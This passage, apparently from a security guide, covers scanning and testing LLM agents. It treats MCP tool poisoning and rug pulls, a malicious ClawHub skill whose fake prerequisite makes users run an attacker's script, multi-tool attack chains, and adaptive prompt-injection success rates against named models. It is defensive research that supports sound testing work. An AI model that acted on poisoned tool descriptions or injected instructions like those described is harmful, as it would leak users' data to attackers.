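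Some scanners also check whether the program can reach the vulnerable code. If the fault is in the function that decodes embedded images, the scanner looks for a chain of calls from the shop's code to that function. A converter that only extracts text may have no such chain, and the shop can then install more urgent updates first. The scanner traces calls the way static analysis does, so it can miss a chain where an agent framework hides the link between two functions. A missing chain is also weak evidence of safety if the agent has a tool that runs whatever command the model writes, because that agent can start any program on the machine.

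### Changes that a version check misses

A new release of a library can be malicious, for instance after an attacker takes over its maintainer's account. No advisory exists until somebody notices, and the shops that update fastest install the release first. Updating promptly, which is the right response to flaw 2, therefore carries its own risk.

MCP servers make such changes easier. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the configuration text server makers give to users can include an option to fetch the newest version at every start, so a user may end up running different code from the code they inspected. With a remote server, the customer has no package to inspect, and the operator can change the program at any time without changing the web address in the customer's inventory. Security researchers call a malicious change after approval a "rug pull".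 According to *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), current MCP implementations do not require versions to be signed, keep no record of changes and do not check where an update came from.

An agent's supply chain also includes the text that describes its tools. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends the name, description and parameters of each of its tools. This information becomes part of the context, and the model cannot check whether a description is true. Whoever writes the description can add instructions to it, which is known as tool poisoning. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the description contains an instruction to call the tool after every other tool and give it their results for a "security check". In the refund agent, such a tool would collect every order record the agent looked up.

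Zhao and colleagues tested a poisoned description on ten combinations of model and application, 15 times each, and it worked in 89.3% of the trials. The models date from 2025, so the rate is weak evidence about current ones. The differences between applications are more informative. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack always worked in a simple open-source application and never in the code editor Cursor. When the researchers gave the simple application Cursor's system prompt, the success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%. Because the same description can work in one agent and fail in another, a scanner that checks only the description can't determine whether the attack will succeed in a given agent.

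Skills give their authors even more influence, because a skill's main file, SKILL.md, is meant to contain instructions. The refund agent gives those instructions the shop's own authority (flaw 3). A dependency scanner can record the skill's name and version, but it has no advisory to match against a new instruction to copy every reply to an outside address.

### The yahoofinance skill

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes an attack that consisted almost entirely of written instructions. Someone published a skill called yahoofinance on ClawHub, the public registry of skills for OpenClaw. It claimed to retrieve stock data but had no finance functions. The "Prerequisites" section of its SKILL.md listed a separate utility whose name resembled OpenClaw's own. To install it, Windows users had to download an archive and run the program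 inside, while Mac users had to copy a command from a web page into their terminal. The command displayed a plausible web address, but an encoded part of the command fetched and ran a script from the attacker's server.

The package contained no executable program, so scanning it for malicious code would have found nothing. OpenClaw put the package's text into the model's context as trusted instructions, and the agent passed them on to its user. If the user followed them, the attacker's program ran outside OpenClaw's command restrictions, which cover only commands the agent runs.

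| Stage | Check | Likely result for yahoofinance |
|---|---|---|
| Before installation | Dependency scan | No match, because only the prose mentions the utility |
| Before installation | Malware scan of the package | No match, because the package contains no program |
| Before installation | A person or model compares SKILL.md with the skill's stated purpose | Good chance of detection, since looking up share prices does not require a stranger's program |
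| Before installation | Follow the links on an isolated machine | Could expose the Mac script; the Windows files appeared to be encrypted |
| Installation | Hash or signature check | Passes |
| Use | Block unknown programs on the user's computer | Could stop the attack after the agent has relayed the instructions |

Suwansathit and colleagues criticise OpenClaw for installing skills without checking hashes or signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Checking hashes or signatures would help against later tampering, but here it would only have confirmed that the user had received the attacker's package intact.

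*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found the same trick, a fake prerequisite, in 607 (86.3%) of the 703 malicious skills it collected from ClawHub. Two accounts had published 569 of the 703. Cisco's Skill Scanner detected 98.2% of the collection in the mode that adds a language model to its fixed rules, so a scan before installation would probably catch a skill like yahoofinance today.

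### How scanners inspect MCP servers

The method that uses the fewest resources is to search tool descriptions for phrases common in attacks. Cisco's MCP Scanner, a separate product from its Skill Scanner, has ten sets of such rules. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it in this pattern-only mode in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They altered 31 real MCP servers by hand, as an attacker might, and recorded an agent's sessions with them. The scanner flagged 116 of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect, a recall of 15.9%. It also flagged 16.3% of the 1,140 other sessions, which is its false-positive rate. An alert was therefore almost no evidence of an attack, since about 38% of the flagged sessions were malicious, compared with 39% of all sessions.

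That false-positive rate is probably overstated, because King and colleagues also counted a session as harmless if a tampered server was present but its attack never took effect. A scanner is right to flag such a server. The recall is still low, and they give two explanations for it. First, a rule for coercive descriptions looks for set phrases, such as a warning that a tool "will not work unless" something else happens first, and the researchers' descriptions made similar demands in other words. Second, 52 of the 82 malicious alterations changed only what the tools did, for example by making a tool read a password file during an otherwise normal call. These alterations left the tool list identical byte for byte, so no scanner can find them by inspecting the list.

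Using a language model to assess the description helps a scanner handle paraphrases but introduces other errors. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports that Cisco's scanner flagged 32 of 130 harmless servers (24.6%) because its model relied on descriptions and classified legitimately powerful tools as unsafe. The scanner also missed 95 of 130 servers whose tools contained coding errors, which descriptions seldom reveal.

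Zhao and colleagues compared two scanners on 120 malicious servers that they generated from a stock of parts, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. mcp-scan, from the security company Invariant Labs, mainly examines tool descriptions and how data could flow between tools. It flagged 4 of the 120, all with poisoned tool descriptions. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard also uses a language model to inspect the source code and configuration. It found all ten servers with malicious start-up code, but only four of the ten with poisoned tool descriptions. Each scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes, and the results varied between runs. The test included no harmless servers, so it did not measure either tool's false alarms. AI-Infra-Guard ran on GPT-4o, and a current model might do better.

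A scanner can also compare a server with an earlier, approved state. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes a scanner called Corvus that requests the tool list and records each tool's name and a hash of its schema (the formal description of its inputs). It requests the list again 30 seconds later or after calling a tool, and raises an alarm if the list has changed without the notice that a server is supposed to send. This method doesn't require a list of suspicious phrases or any judgment about what the words mean. But a server that changes its tools a week later will pass a 30-second test, so the agent's owner has to keep the hashes and compare them at every connection. This comparison would also miss the 52 alterations that left the tool list unchanged.

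### Why tests of skill scanners disagree

Skill scanners use the same methods and often also examine a skill's scripts. Three evaluations from 2026 got very different results, even for the same product.

| Evaluation | Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues (June) | Sentry, with a model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| | Cisco, with a model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| | AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
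| | Cisco, without a model | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| | Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| | VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Wang and colleagues (August) | SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| | Cisco, without a model | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| | SkillSpector, without a model | 0% | 0.6% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues (November) | Cisco, without a model | 91% | 55% |
| | Cisco, with a model | 85% | 67% |

Without a language model, Cisco's scanner found 2.5%, 35.6% or 91% of the malicious skills, depending on who tested it. Much of the difference probably comes from how the tests were set up. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave the scanners only a skill's main text, without its scripts, and counted only Cisco's two highest grades of alert. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) classified skills by their number of alerts, using a threshold chosen on a separate set of skills.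 That threshold caught nearly all the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. Adding a small language model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, made the results worse. The tests also used different skills, so no single figure from the table describes how well Cisco's scanner works.

Guo and colleagues ran the largest of the three tests, with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, which they presumed harmless. They generated most of the malicious skills with a language model and kept only those whose attack worked when an agent ran them in an isolated environment. Scanners that used a language model found far more malicious skills than scanners that relied on rules or known malware, but they also raised many more false alarms. This is because harmless skills install programs, run commands and request access keys too. A malicious skill differs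 in doing these things when its stated task does not require them.

The important attacks for flaw 3 consist only of instructions. Cisco's scanner with a model caught 32.1% of the skills that slip biased or false content into an agent's answers, and AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8%. A refund skill that nudged customers towards store credit might resemble these skills. Sentry's scanner with a model did far better, catching 97.6% of prompt-injection skills in general. According to the paper's abstract, the strongest detector collapses on such attacks, but the paper's own results contradict this.

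Scanners for ordinary software packages can't replace scanners built for skills. Guo and colleagues also tested GuardDog, which looks for malicious Python and JavaScript packages, and it found 15.4% of the malicious skills. Microsoft's OSSGadget found 97.3%, but it also flagged 3,587 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

Figures that developers report for their own scanners need particular care. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that SkillFortify, Bhardwaj's own tool, found 250 of 270 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 270 harmless ones. In the test by Wang and colleagues, SkillFortify flagged half of the harmless skills. Bhardwaj had generated the harmless skills in the original test to be free of suspicious behaviour, and acknowledges that real ones, which routinely run programs and use the network, would be a harder test. *Securing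 the AI Agent* (2026) reports that AI-Infra-Guard, with the strongest language models, scores above 0.98 on its makers' own benchmark for F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. With a smaller model, it scored 0.856 on the skills collected by Guo and colleagues.

False alarms fall sharply when a scanner also observes what a skill does when it runs. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill in an isolated environment and gave a language model a record of the run along with the static findings. The model found 68 of the 80 malicious skills and flagged 5 of the 60 harmless ones. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether a suspicious effect disappears when the skill is switched off, and whether the advertised task requires that effect. On one benchmark, it found 96% of the harmful skills and flagged 4.15% of the harmless ones, while other model-based scanners flagged 43%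 to 54% of the harmless ones.

### How much a clean result says

The value of a clean result depends on how common malicious skills are and how many of them the scanner misses. Guo and colleagues cite Snyk's count of 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on ClawHub. If each payload was in a separate skill, about 1.9% of the skills were malicious.

At the rates in the table, Sentry's scanner would flag nearly all of those 19 malicious skills, along with about 230 harmless ones, so about one alert in 13 would be correct. Among the skills it passed, the share of malicious ones would fall from 1.9% to about 0.04%. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines, would lower that share only to 1.5%. These estimates assume that attackers use the same mix of attacks as the benchmark. On the 703 skills that attackers had actually published, VirusTotal's recall was 87.9%, because it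 recognises the malware that most of them deliver. At that recall, a clean result would leave a risk of about 0.2%. Any of these figures could be too optimistic if attackers test their skills against the scanner before publishing them.

A team with only one skill to scan can rule out a false alarm by reading that skill carefully, so the more sensitive scanner is the better choice. On ClawHub, which lists over 64,000 skills, the same scanner would raise roughly 15,000 false alarms.

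A clean dependency scan means that the listed versions matched no advisory in the database that day. A clean scan of an MCP server or a skill means that the inspected text and code did not trigger the scanner's rules or its model. Neither result covers the next version or how much authority the design gives the component. Once the shop had updated its PDF library, the refund agent could pass every scan in this section and still have flaw 3.

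### Keeping an approved state

Much of the remaining risk comes from change, which a shop can control better than it can detect malice. Controlling change for the refund agent takes four steps.

1. **Make an inventory.** The shop lists every library, MCP server and skill, with its version, its source and the person who approved it. The list should include remote servers, and anything that a SKILL.md asks the agent or its users to install.

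2. **Pin the versions.** The shop installs exact versions, removes automatic-update options from the server configuration, and loads the skill from its own copy. The skill's author then can't give the agent new orders until the shop accepts a new version, which makes flaw 3 less dangerous. Pinning also holds back security repairs, so the shop should compare the inventory with new advisories every day, even if nothing in the agent has changed.

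3. **Record hashes.** The shop stores a hash of each skill file and of each tool's name, description and parameters. At every connection, ordinary code compares the current list with the stored one. If they differ, the agent stops using that server until a person has read the change.

4. **Scan again after every change.** A new version, a changed description or a new tool each calls for a fresh scan and a reading of the new text. The scan itself needs an isolated machine if the scanner starts the server, as mcp-scan does, because any malicious start-up code will run before the scan finishes.

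A team cannot pin a remote server to a fixed version, and the hash covers only the tool descriptions the server provides. If the operator changes what a tool does but not its description, comparing hashes will not reveal the change. The team can run its own copy of the server where the licence allows, or send the remote server only data whose exposure it could tolerate.

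## Testing the running agent

A stored hash can show that a tool's description has changed, but someone has to call the tool to see what it does. Dynamic scanners do this automatically. They find the places where a running system accepts input, called entry points, send inputs to each one, and check the responses with an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether a response shows a failure. For ordinary software, a simple oracle is that the program must not crash.

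### Finding the open order server

Flaw 4, the order server that answers without a login, is a good target for a dynamic scanner.

1. **Discover.** The scanner sends the message that opens every MCP session to the server's address. If it gets a valid reply, it requests the list of tools. The list includes the order lookup and shows that the tool needs an order number.

2. **Send.** The scanner calls the lookup with the number of a test order and no password or access key.

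3. **Judge.** The oracle is that the server must refuse. If the test order comes back, the scanner reports missing authentication. A reply of "no such order" is also a failure, because it means the server searched the database for a stranger.

This oracle suits an order database but would be wrong for a server that publishes weather forecasts, so someone has to tell the scanner which servers should require a login. The shop should scan from both the internet and its office, because a scan from the internet may not reach the order server, while any laptop in the office can.

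Some flaws require subtler evidence that an attack worked, such as the size or timing of a response. *Exposed by Design* gives two examples from its scanner, Corvus. One server's search tool copied the user's words into a database command. Corvus sent words that made the search condition true for every record, and the response was much larger than usual, which confirmed the SQL injection without anyone reading the records. Another server's tool fetched any web address. When Corvus gave it the internal address where Amazon's cloud servers obtain their credentials, the reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with a baseline of 0.3 seconds. The paper concludes that the server could reach the credentials, but the delay alone doesn't establish this, because a blocked connection can also take a long time to fail.

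### A survey of exposed MCP servers

The same study used Corvus to survey MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026. It collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, such as package registries and certificate logs, and confirmed 640 working servers. Corvus ran its full tests on 414 of them, and the study's only researcher verified 68 reportable vulnerabilities by hand. The paper also reports how many servers Corvus flagged for each type of flaw, such as 38 for command injection, but it does not measure how many of those flags are correct.

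The survey's main figure is that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard way to grant access without sharing a password, but some of those servers required an access key or a fixed token instead. Only one scan counted servers that required no credentials, and it found 106 among 464 (23%). Both percentages leave out servers that demanded a login before the opening exchange, because the survey never confirmed them as MCP servers. The share of all MCP servers that are open to strangers is therefore probably lower than 23%.

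The survey also found 687 tools that, judging mostly by their names and descriptions, appeared to run shell commands without authentication. Of the 464 exposed servers in one scan, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared three days later, so a list of remote servers that a company checked last month may already be out of date.

### When a harmful response looks normal

Crashes and error messages are a poor way to detect an agent misusing a permission it legitimately holds. If an attacker emails the refund agent and tricks it into sending them another customer's order history, the lookup and the delivery both succeed and the log contains no errors. A general-purpose scanner has no rule for distinguishing these two calls from the same calls made for a customer who asks about their own order.

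Testers who know the rule can write an oracle for it. They might create two test customers, give the second one an order with a unique number, and send the agent hostile emails from the first. If the second customer's order number appears in any message to the first, the agent has failed. This oracle takes little effort and is precise, but it covers only one rule. It would miss a refund to the wrong account, or a summary of the order that left out the number.

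It helps to record every step of a run as well as its outcome. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) note in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* that an agent can take an open-ended series of actions, and that failures often come from interactions between its parts, which makes them hard to reproduce. They published 10,796 records of complete runs of an NVIDIA research assistant, many of them attacks with and without defences. For the refund agent, such a record would include the agent's lookup of the second customer's order even if it never mailed the details.

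### How VIPER-MCP confirms a coding error

Dynamic testing can also do some of the checking that makes static analysis laborious. *VIPER-MCP* describes a tool that starts from static warnings about an MCP server and tries to carry out each attack through an agent. If the refund agent's converter were an MCP tool, VIPER-MCP would test flaw 1, the attachment's name, as follows.

1. **Taint alert.** VIPER-MCP runs CodeQL with its own rules, which treat the parameters of every MCP tool as untrusted. CodeQL reports a path from the file name to the shell.

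2. **Matching tool.** The alert gives only a file and a line, but an agent has to request a tool by name. VIPER-MCP finds the function that contains the start of the path and matches it to the converter tool.

3. **Generated prompt.** A language model writes four requests that should lead an agent to call the converter with a malicious file name. Each has a different style. One, for example, presents the task as diagnosing a fault.

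4. **Instrumented run.** A test agent receives the requests and calls the server's tools. VIPER-MCP has attached monitoring code to the dangerous functions, so it records whether the malicious text reached the shell.

5. **Revision.** If the agent called the wrong tool, a model rewrites the request. If it called the right tool with a harmless value, the model changes only the value.

6. **Confirmed effect.** In its large survey, VIPER-MCP counted a vulnerability only if the attack had an observable effect, such as the injected command running.

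The revisions are necessary because a language model often makes a malicious value harmless before passing it on. One server had a tool for the version-control program Git, and a file path given to the tool could carry an extra command. The test agent first supplied an ordinary path. In later rounds it received the malicious path but neutralised the special characters. The attack worked only in the eighth round, so a tester who stopped after the first attempt would have missed the vulnerability.

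VIPER-MCP scanned 39,884 open-source repositories and found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Its makers also compared it with two other scanners on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and 130 harmless ones.

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers missed, of 130 | Harmless servers flagged, of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 10 (7.7%) | 0 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 83 (63.8%) | 56 (43.1%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 95 (73.1%) | 32 (24.6%) |

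MCPSafetyScanner tests running servers without first analysing their code, so it often failed to reach the vulnerable part. Cisco's scanner assessed the servers from their descriptions.

The comparison favours VIPER-MCP because 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers were originally found using the tool itself. According to the paper, all ten misses were vulnerability types that VIPER-MCP does not check for, such as SQL injection, so they must be among the other 63 servers. Its miss rate on those 63 was about 16%, which is still a good result and a better guide than the overall 7.7% to how it would perform on vulnerabilities found by others.

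The result also depends on the language model that writes and judges the attacks. With GPT-5.4-mini in that role, VIPER-MCP triggered vulnerabilities in 83 to 88 of the 130 servers, depending on the test agent's model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it triggered at most two, because that model refused to write the attacks. A release team should therefore check that its testing tool sent attacks before accepting a clean report.

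VIPER-MCP looks for only three types of flaw: command injection, path traversal, and requests to addresses the server should not contact. It does not cover authentication or deployment configuration, so it would not look for flaw 4. It also excludes tools designed to run privileged commands, because running commands is their purpose. An agent that has such a tool and reads strangers' emails could therefore pass the test, even though anyone who can email it might be able to run commands on its machine.

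### Flaws that span several tools

Some attacks need several tools, each of which seems safe alone. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an MCP server with two tools. One runs shell commands but refuses any that contain a forbidden word, and the other writes files. An attacker can use the second tool to write a forbidden command into a file, then use the first to run the file. The first tool allows this because it checks only the command it receives, which has just the file's name in it.

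Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) present *ChainFuzzer*, a dynamic tester for such combinations. They argue that earlier testers, including AgentFuzz, mostly test one tool call at a time. ChainFuzzer starts from tools whose code can pass their input to a dangerous function, then works backwards to find other tools that could supply that input. The link may be direct, as when a search tool returns a web address that a download tool uses, or through a stored file or database record. A language model discards sequences that no realistic task would need.

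To make an agent follow the sequence, ChainFuzzer writes a request that describes the steps, runs the agent, compares the recorded steps with the planned ones, and repairs the request where they differ. It accepts a request only after the agent has followed the whole sequence five times in a row. In a sample of 200 sequences, the first version of the request succeeded in 27% of runs and the repaired version in 95%. ChainFuzzer then adds malicious data and applies a test that depends on the type of danger. A network request, for example, meets the test only if the attacker's data changed its destination to an internal address.

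ChainFuzzer found 365 vulnerabilities in 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools in total, and only one agent had none. Of these vulnerabilities, 302 (83%) required more than one tool. Testing took an average of 3.4 hours per agent. The results show that the tools can combine to cause harm, but not how often an outsider could make them do so, because ChainFuzzer, acting as the user, tells the agent which steps to take. In 225 cases, the malicious data also came from the user, and in the other 140 it came from outside content such as a web page. The check for command execution requires only that the attacker's data reach the function that runs commands, so it may count some tools that exist to run whatever command they receive.

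Zha and colleagues studied combinations on a larger scale with SCAN-MCP, a mainly static tool that uses language models to propose attacks. Across 10,121 MCP servers, it produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved several tools. Most of the reports are unconfirmed. For a sample of 100 servers, analysts tested all 150 reports by hand in an isolated environment and reproduced the predicted effect in 124 (83%), including 19 of the 20 that involved several tools.

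As a control, the analysts also restored the same starting state for each of the 19 confirmed combinations and called only the final tool, trying several variations of its input. The harmful effect never occurred, so a scanner that tests each tool separately would probably have missed all 19.

The 83% precision may not hold for all 27,123 reports, because servers with 50 or more tools accounted for 31% of the multi-tool reports in the full survey but none in the sample. SCAN-MCP also misses real flaws. When the researchers switched off the filters that discard doubtful proposals, it made 519 reports on the same 100 servers, and the analysts confirmed 168. The filtered version found 124 of those 168, so its recall is at most 74%, and lower if both versions missed other flaws.

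### Testing for prompt injection

VIPER-MCP and ChainFuzzer look for code that lets malicious data reach a dangerous function. Prompt-injection tests instead measure how often the model follows instructions from an untrusted party, so they produce a success rate rather than a faulty line of code to repair.

Each test needs a legitimate task, a place where the attacker's text enters, a goal for the attacker, and an oracle that detects when the attacker has reached that goal. Flaw 7 in the refund agent is the combination of strangers' emails, customer records and the send-mail tool. A test for it could use answering the complaint about the headphones as the task and put the attacker's text in the PDF receipt. The attacker's goal would be to obtain the second test customer's order, and the oracle would search outgoing mail for that order's number.

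Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants something harmless but unrelated to the user's task. In one, the user books a tutoring session, and text in the booking tool's reply tries to make the model record specific blood pressure readings. The attack succeeds only if the model calls the right tool with almost exactly the right values. Because the goal is harmless, the model cannot pass just by recognising a dangerous request and has to ignore instructions from third parties. The results may therefore overstate how often a harmful request would succeed.

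A team also cannot replace this test by asking the model whether a text contains an attack. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models both ways on the same web pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injected instruction during a task, the same model identified the page as an attack when asked to classify it.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The easiest prompt-injection test to run replays a fixed set of attacks. It can show when a change has made the agent more vulnerable, but Kurakin and colleagues report that fixed sets had stopped working against leading models by mid-2025. Even attacks that people devised for a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time when replayed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

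A real attacker can change an attack that fails. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters on 1,024 web-browsing tasks. They started with injected text, mostly from real websites, and ran each agent in an isolated environment. If the attack failed, one language model examined the run to work out why, and another rewrote the text. They allowed up to 64 attempts per task and defined what counted as success before the first attempt.

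| Agent's model | Original text succeeded | Succeeded within 64 attempts | Within 64 attempts, goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

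The test with the original text would have given the wrong ranking and the wrong level of risk. GPT-5.5 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5 in that test, but the adaptive attacker succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.5. The last column covers goals that required the agent to change something, for example by issuing a refund, rather than just give a false answer. These goals were harder to achieve against every model, so a team should report them separately.

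Newer models are more robust, but they have the same weakness. Kurakin and colleagues built an attacker from 16 cooperating AI agents. The agents shared notes and their best attempts, and together they could make 320 attempts per scenario. The most robust model tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios when any of three smaller Gemini models ran the attack. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack against itself, it resisted 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and all 320 in 66. The researchers switched off Google's separate defences around the model, so a complete product might do better. Three leading open-weight models resisted in only one scenario out of 100.

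A clean result can therefore become outdated when attackers get a better model, even if the agent has not changed. The result also depends on which kinds of attack the testers try. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that robustness is a worst-case property, so a test that leaves out one technique can overstate it, however well the attacker adapts when using the others. Some developers now train models to attack. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one whose attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. This difference is another reason to repeat the tests whenever an agent's model changes.

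### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the shop runs 300 prompt-injection tests on the refund agent and none succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero. If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

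p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean runs, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were higher, the probability of 300 clean runs would be below 5%. The shop would need 3,000 clean runs to lower the bound to 0.1%. A single success in 300 runs would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. By the same rule, VIPER-MCP's record of no false alarms on 130 harmless servers is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 2.3%.

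The runs have to be independent. If the shop sends one email 300 times, the bound applies only to that email. Sending 30 different emails ten times each gives weaker evidence than sending 300 different emails, because an email that fails once will probably fail again. The shop also has to clear the agent's memory between runs so that one test cannot influence the next.

Even a correct bound of 1% on an attack's success rate offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 47% in 64 attempts and 95% in 300.

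An adaptive attacker does better still, because the bound describes an average over the emails the shop happened to test, and an attacker can choose a different email. Suppose one wording in 10,000 always works. A random sample of 300 wordings would miss it 97% of the time. The shop would then correctly conclude that the average success rate is below 1%, but an attacker who found that wording would succeed every time.

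This effect can be large. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the original injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 on about 0.5% of tasks. At that rate, repeating the same text 64 times would have succeeded on at most about 27% of tasks, but rewriting it after each failure succeeded on 65%. In the test by Kurakin and colleagues, three weaker attackers each made 15,000 attempts on Gemini 4 Argon and never succeeded. For each of them, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.02% on the success rate. The stronger attacker, allowed the same number of attempts, succeeded in 13 of the same 100 scenarios.

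The shop should therefore report its result together with the agent's model and defences, the attacker's model, the number of attempts per scenario, and the oracle used to decide whether an attack succeeded. "No successful attacks in 300 runs" could describe a replay of old attacks or a determined search for new ones. In either case, a better attacker might still succeed, so the shop also needs a design that limits the damage from a successful injection.

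## Trust assumptions that scanners do not report

Flaw 5 in the refund agent is that it recognises staff by the name shown beside an email address. Anyone can pass this check by typing a manager's name into the settings of an email program. A scanner would probably report nothing, because the code compares the name with a list of employees, as its programmers intended, and performs no dangerous operation.

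A scanner compares code or behaviour with a rule, but a design flaw conforms to the rules that the system's builders wrote. Finding the flaw therefore requires a statement from outside the code of what the system should trust. This argument holds for flaw 5, but it is too strong as a general claim about design flaws.

### Where the argument needs qualifying

Most scanners compare what they scan with rules, whether taint rules, oracles or advisories. A scanner that uses a language model is a partial exception, because the model can draw on general knowledge that nobody wrote down as a rule. For example, it may flag that display names are easy to fake, but it cannot determine which employees may see which orders unless the shop supplies that information.

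A design flaw also conforms to its builders' rules, by definition, but a scanner can apply rules that other people wrote. That is how a dynamic scanner can report the open order server (flaw 4) even though the shop built it as intended. Static scanners can do something similar. The ClawAudit test by Zhang, Li and colleagues included ten OpenClaw advisories for missing authentication. Adding the ClawAudit rules to the standard ones raised the number Semgrep found from five to eight, and the number CodeQL found from three to all ten. The sample is small, the scoring was lenient, and in some cases the designers may have planned the check and a programmer forgotten it. Even so, the results are evidence that scanners can find a missing security mechanism.

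A tool might infer what to trust from the rest of the program instead of relying on a statement from outside the code. Zhang, Li and colleagues propose this as future work and call it policy mining. The tool would collect clues from permission functions, configuration files and earlier repairs, and derive a policy, for example that every operation on a workspace must first check who owns it. It would then report the operations that break the policy. If nine of an agent's functions checked who owned an order and a tenth did not, such a tool could flag the tenth even if nobody had written the rule down.

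This can work only where most of the code is right. If every function rests on the same mistaken assumption, the tool will treat the mistake as the policy. The refund agent has one check for staff and one account for looking up orders, so the tool would have nothing to compare either with.

Once somebody has described a flaw, people can also write a rule to detect it. ClawAudit's large gains on symbolic links and path traversal are good evidence of this. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a language model could draft new rules from an advisory and its fix, with a person checking the result, which would make each discovery less work to reuse. But somebody still has to recognise the flaw the first time, and the rule then finds only later cases with similar code. Incomplete denylists were hard to detect with ClawAudit's rules because they have no recognisable pattern in code.

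A scanner can report a design flaw once someone has noticed the mistaken assumption behind it, in that system or another, and described it in terms a program can check. People do this for assumptions that many products share, but seldom for one that only a single organization makes.

### The study of 470 OpenClaw advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence about trust assumptions in a real agent. They studied 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, sorted them by the affected part of the system, and read some of the repairs line by line. They concluded that OpenClaw's developers had built each part as if all its input came from a cooperative source, and had let each part make its own decisions about trust.

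| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories, February | Advisories, April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which connects the other parts | 40 | 121 |
| Messaging channels | 35 | 119 |
| Rules on which commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Tool calls | 40 | 69 |
| Container that isolates the agent's tools | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| Model's context | 5 | 11 |
| Other | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

Some of the study's figures need care because its detailed sections, which contain most of the evidence about causes, use counts from the February set. For example, the study attributes 13 of the 35 channel advisories known in February to names that a user can change, but does not give the corresponding number for April.

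The study by Suwansathit and colleagues can explain how particular assumptions led to vulnerabilities. It can't be used to estimate what share of an agent's flaws a scanner would miss, because the researchers did not run any scanners or count how many of the 470 were design flaws. The study also overlaps heavily with the ClawAudit benchmark, which draws on the same project's advisories, so the two are not independent evidence.

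### Names that anyone can copy

Users can give OpenClaw instructions through messaging platforms such as Telegram, Slack and Discord. The owner writes an allowlist of people whose messages the agent should accept. Each platform has its own adapter, a piece of code that checks the sender against that list.

The chat service Nextcloud Talk gives every account a permanent identifier and a display name, which the user can change at any time. OpenClaw's adapter accepted a match on either one. In simplified form, it worked like this:

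```
if sender_id is on the allowlist: accept
if sender_name is on the allowlist: accept
```

Suppose the allowlist contains "alice", the permanent identifier of the owner's colleague. Any other user of the same Nextcloud service could change their display name to "alice" and start giving the agent orders. This takes no special privileges.

The developers had chosen this behaviour. Their function recorded whether it had matched the identifier or the name, and Suwansathit and colleagues infer that the developers saw names as a convenience for owners. The Telegram adapter also accepted usernames, although someone else can claim a Telegram username after its user gives it up. One of OpenClaw's automated tests sent a group message from a listed username and checked that the agent accepted it, so the vulnerable behaviour passed the test. When the developers fixed the adapter, they kept the test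 and reversed the expected result.

To repair the Nextcloud adapter, the developers deleted the name comparison and the parameter that passed the name into the function. The function already compared the permanent identifier, so they needed no new security mechanism. They also removed "name" from the function's list of possible results, so the compiler now reports an error in any code that still relies on a match by name.

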